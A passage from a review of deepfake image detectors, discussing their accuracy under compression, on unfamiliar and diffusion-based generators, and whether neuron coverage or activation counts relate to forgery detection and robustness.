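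These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. A score that hardly changes may have been wrong from the start, just as a count can stay stable when the classification is wrong. Xu also gives the size of the test set as 25,418 images in one place and 254,166 in another. The larger number is the size of the whole dataset, which includes the training images, and the detectors might be unusually stable on those.

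In the *DEEPFAKER* tests, strong compression made forgeries from three generation methods harder to detect, but it made those from a fourth, FOMM, easier to detect. An average over several generators can hide such differences.

### Forgeries from unfamiliar generators

A change of generator can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as heavy processing can. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?*, trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others without training them on any new examples. To find out why some failed, they tested the nine worst performers trained on Celeb-DF v2 on a further dataset, whose forgeries were made by the same method as those in the training data. These are the accuracies of three of the nine.

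| Detector | Celeb-DF v2 | Average of four unfamiliar datasets | New dataset, same generation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 97.6% | 55.3% | 80.2% |
| Xception | 99.1% | 54.3% | 76.1% |
| EfficientNet | 88.5% | 53.1% | 60.6% |

The accuracy of all nine detectors fell from 85–99% to 53–58% on the four unfamiliar datasets. They did 7 to 25 percentage points better when the forgery method was familiar, so they had apparently learned traces of that method. But even then they scored 17 to 28 points below their original accuracy, which an unfamiliar method can't explain. Li and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on another dataset had learned to recognise particular people. Using the same people in the new images changed the result by less than 10 points, and sometimes made it worse.

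These nine detectors were the worst performers, so they don't represent the average detector. Giving detectors a few examples from the new dataset reduced the losses.

*DEEPFAKER* tested detectors on two face-editing programs that use diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that creates an image by gradually removing noise. Each program made 1,000 images by changing five attributes in 200 photographs. The detectors' average AUC was 58.2% on images from Diff-AE and 46.6% on images from DiffusionCLIP, lower than on faces edited by older generators. *DEEPFAKER* suggests that the detectors failed because their developers had designed them mainly for those older generators.

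Diffusion models and detectors have both changed since 2024, so we can't judge today's best detectors from these figures. The figures are still relevant to FakeSpotter, whose developers trained and tested it before diffusion models were in common use.

### Neuron activity and detector performance

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have compared a forgery detector's neuron coverage or MNC with how much performance it loses under attack, after processing or on new generators. Researchers have studied individual neurons in forgery detectors, neuron counts for diffusion images, and coverage in networks for other tasks.

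Li and colleagues examined a layer of 1,024 neurons in several of their detectors. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the classification by holding its output at a fixed value and observing the effect. They then ranked the neurons separately for the original dataset and each of the four unfamiliar ones. In one MesoNet detector, 407 neurons were in the top half for all five datasets. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 32.

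Li and colleagues hope that detectors built around these "universal" neurons will generalize better. The neurons do overlap across datasets, but the same MesoNet was only 55.3% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. A neuron can contribute strongly to a wrong answer, and a network that applies one bad rule to every dataset would use the same neurons each time. The experiment also doesn't test coverage, because it measures a neuron's effect on the result rather than whether its output exceeds a threshold.

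*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026), the study closest to MNC, compares neuron counts for real and generated images in a network that classifies scenes, such as bathrooms or mountains. It pairs each of 793 photographs with two matching fakes made by versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. One version received only a description of the scene, and the other also received the photograph.

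They treated a neuron as activated if its output reached 80% of its highest value over all the real photographs. MNC's threshold is the layer's average, which is usually much lower. They could match about 25 of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer to a concept such as "desk" or "bridge", and they counted only the activated neurons among those.

| Fake made from | Pairs with equal counts | Higher count for the photograph | Higher count for the fake |
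|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 581 | 137 | 75 |
| Description and photograph | 604 | 134 | 55 |

The photograph in a pair had the higher count more often than the fake did, and the difference is too large to be chance, but it would be of little use to a detector. Someone who picked the image with the lower count as the fake, and tossed a coin for ties, would be right only 54% or 55% of the time.

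The strength of the neurons' responses separated the images better than the counts did. Among neurons whose concept matched an object in the photograph, the output was higher for the photograph than for the fake in 66% of comparisons with the first kind of fake and 74% with the second. These comparisons use different neurons from the counts, so they don't isolate the effect of counting, but they agree with DeepSonar's result on FoR, where the largest output values worked far better than the count.

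Sen Sarma and colleagues also compressed and blurred the real photographs to see whether poor image quality could explain the difference. Moderate compression didn't reproduce the drop in the counts, but stronger blur did change the neurons' activity. A detector based on such counts might therefore mistake a badly blurred photograph for a generated one. The team didn't build a detector, so there are no error rates.

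Outside forgery detection, there is better evidence linking coverage to generalization than to adversarial robustness. Liu and colleagues found that their measure, NAC, correlated positively with how well image classifiers generalized to unfamiliar data, across architectures and datasets. Dong and colleagues had earlier found almost no link between plain neuron coverage and adversarial robustness. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different measures and tested different kinds of robustness.

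The closest test of adversarial robustness on any kind of detector used programs that find people in images. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) compares models retrained with and without coverage. Retraining improved robustness to both attacks and corrupted images, but using coverage brought no significant further gain. Coverage fell in most of the retrained models and rose in some, and these changes didn't consistently match the changes in robustness.
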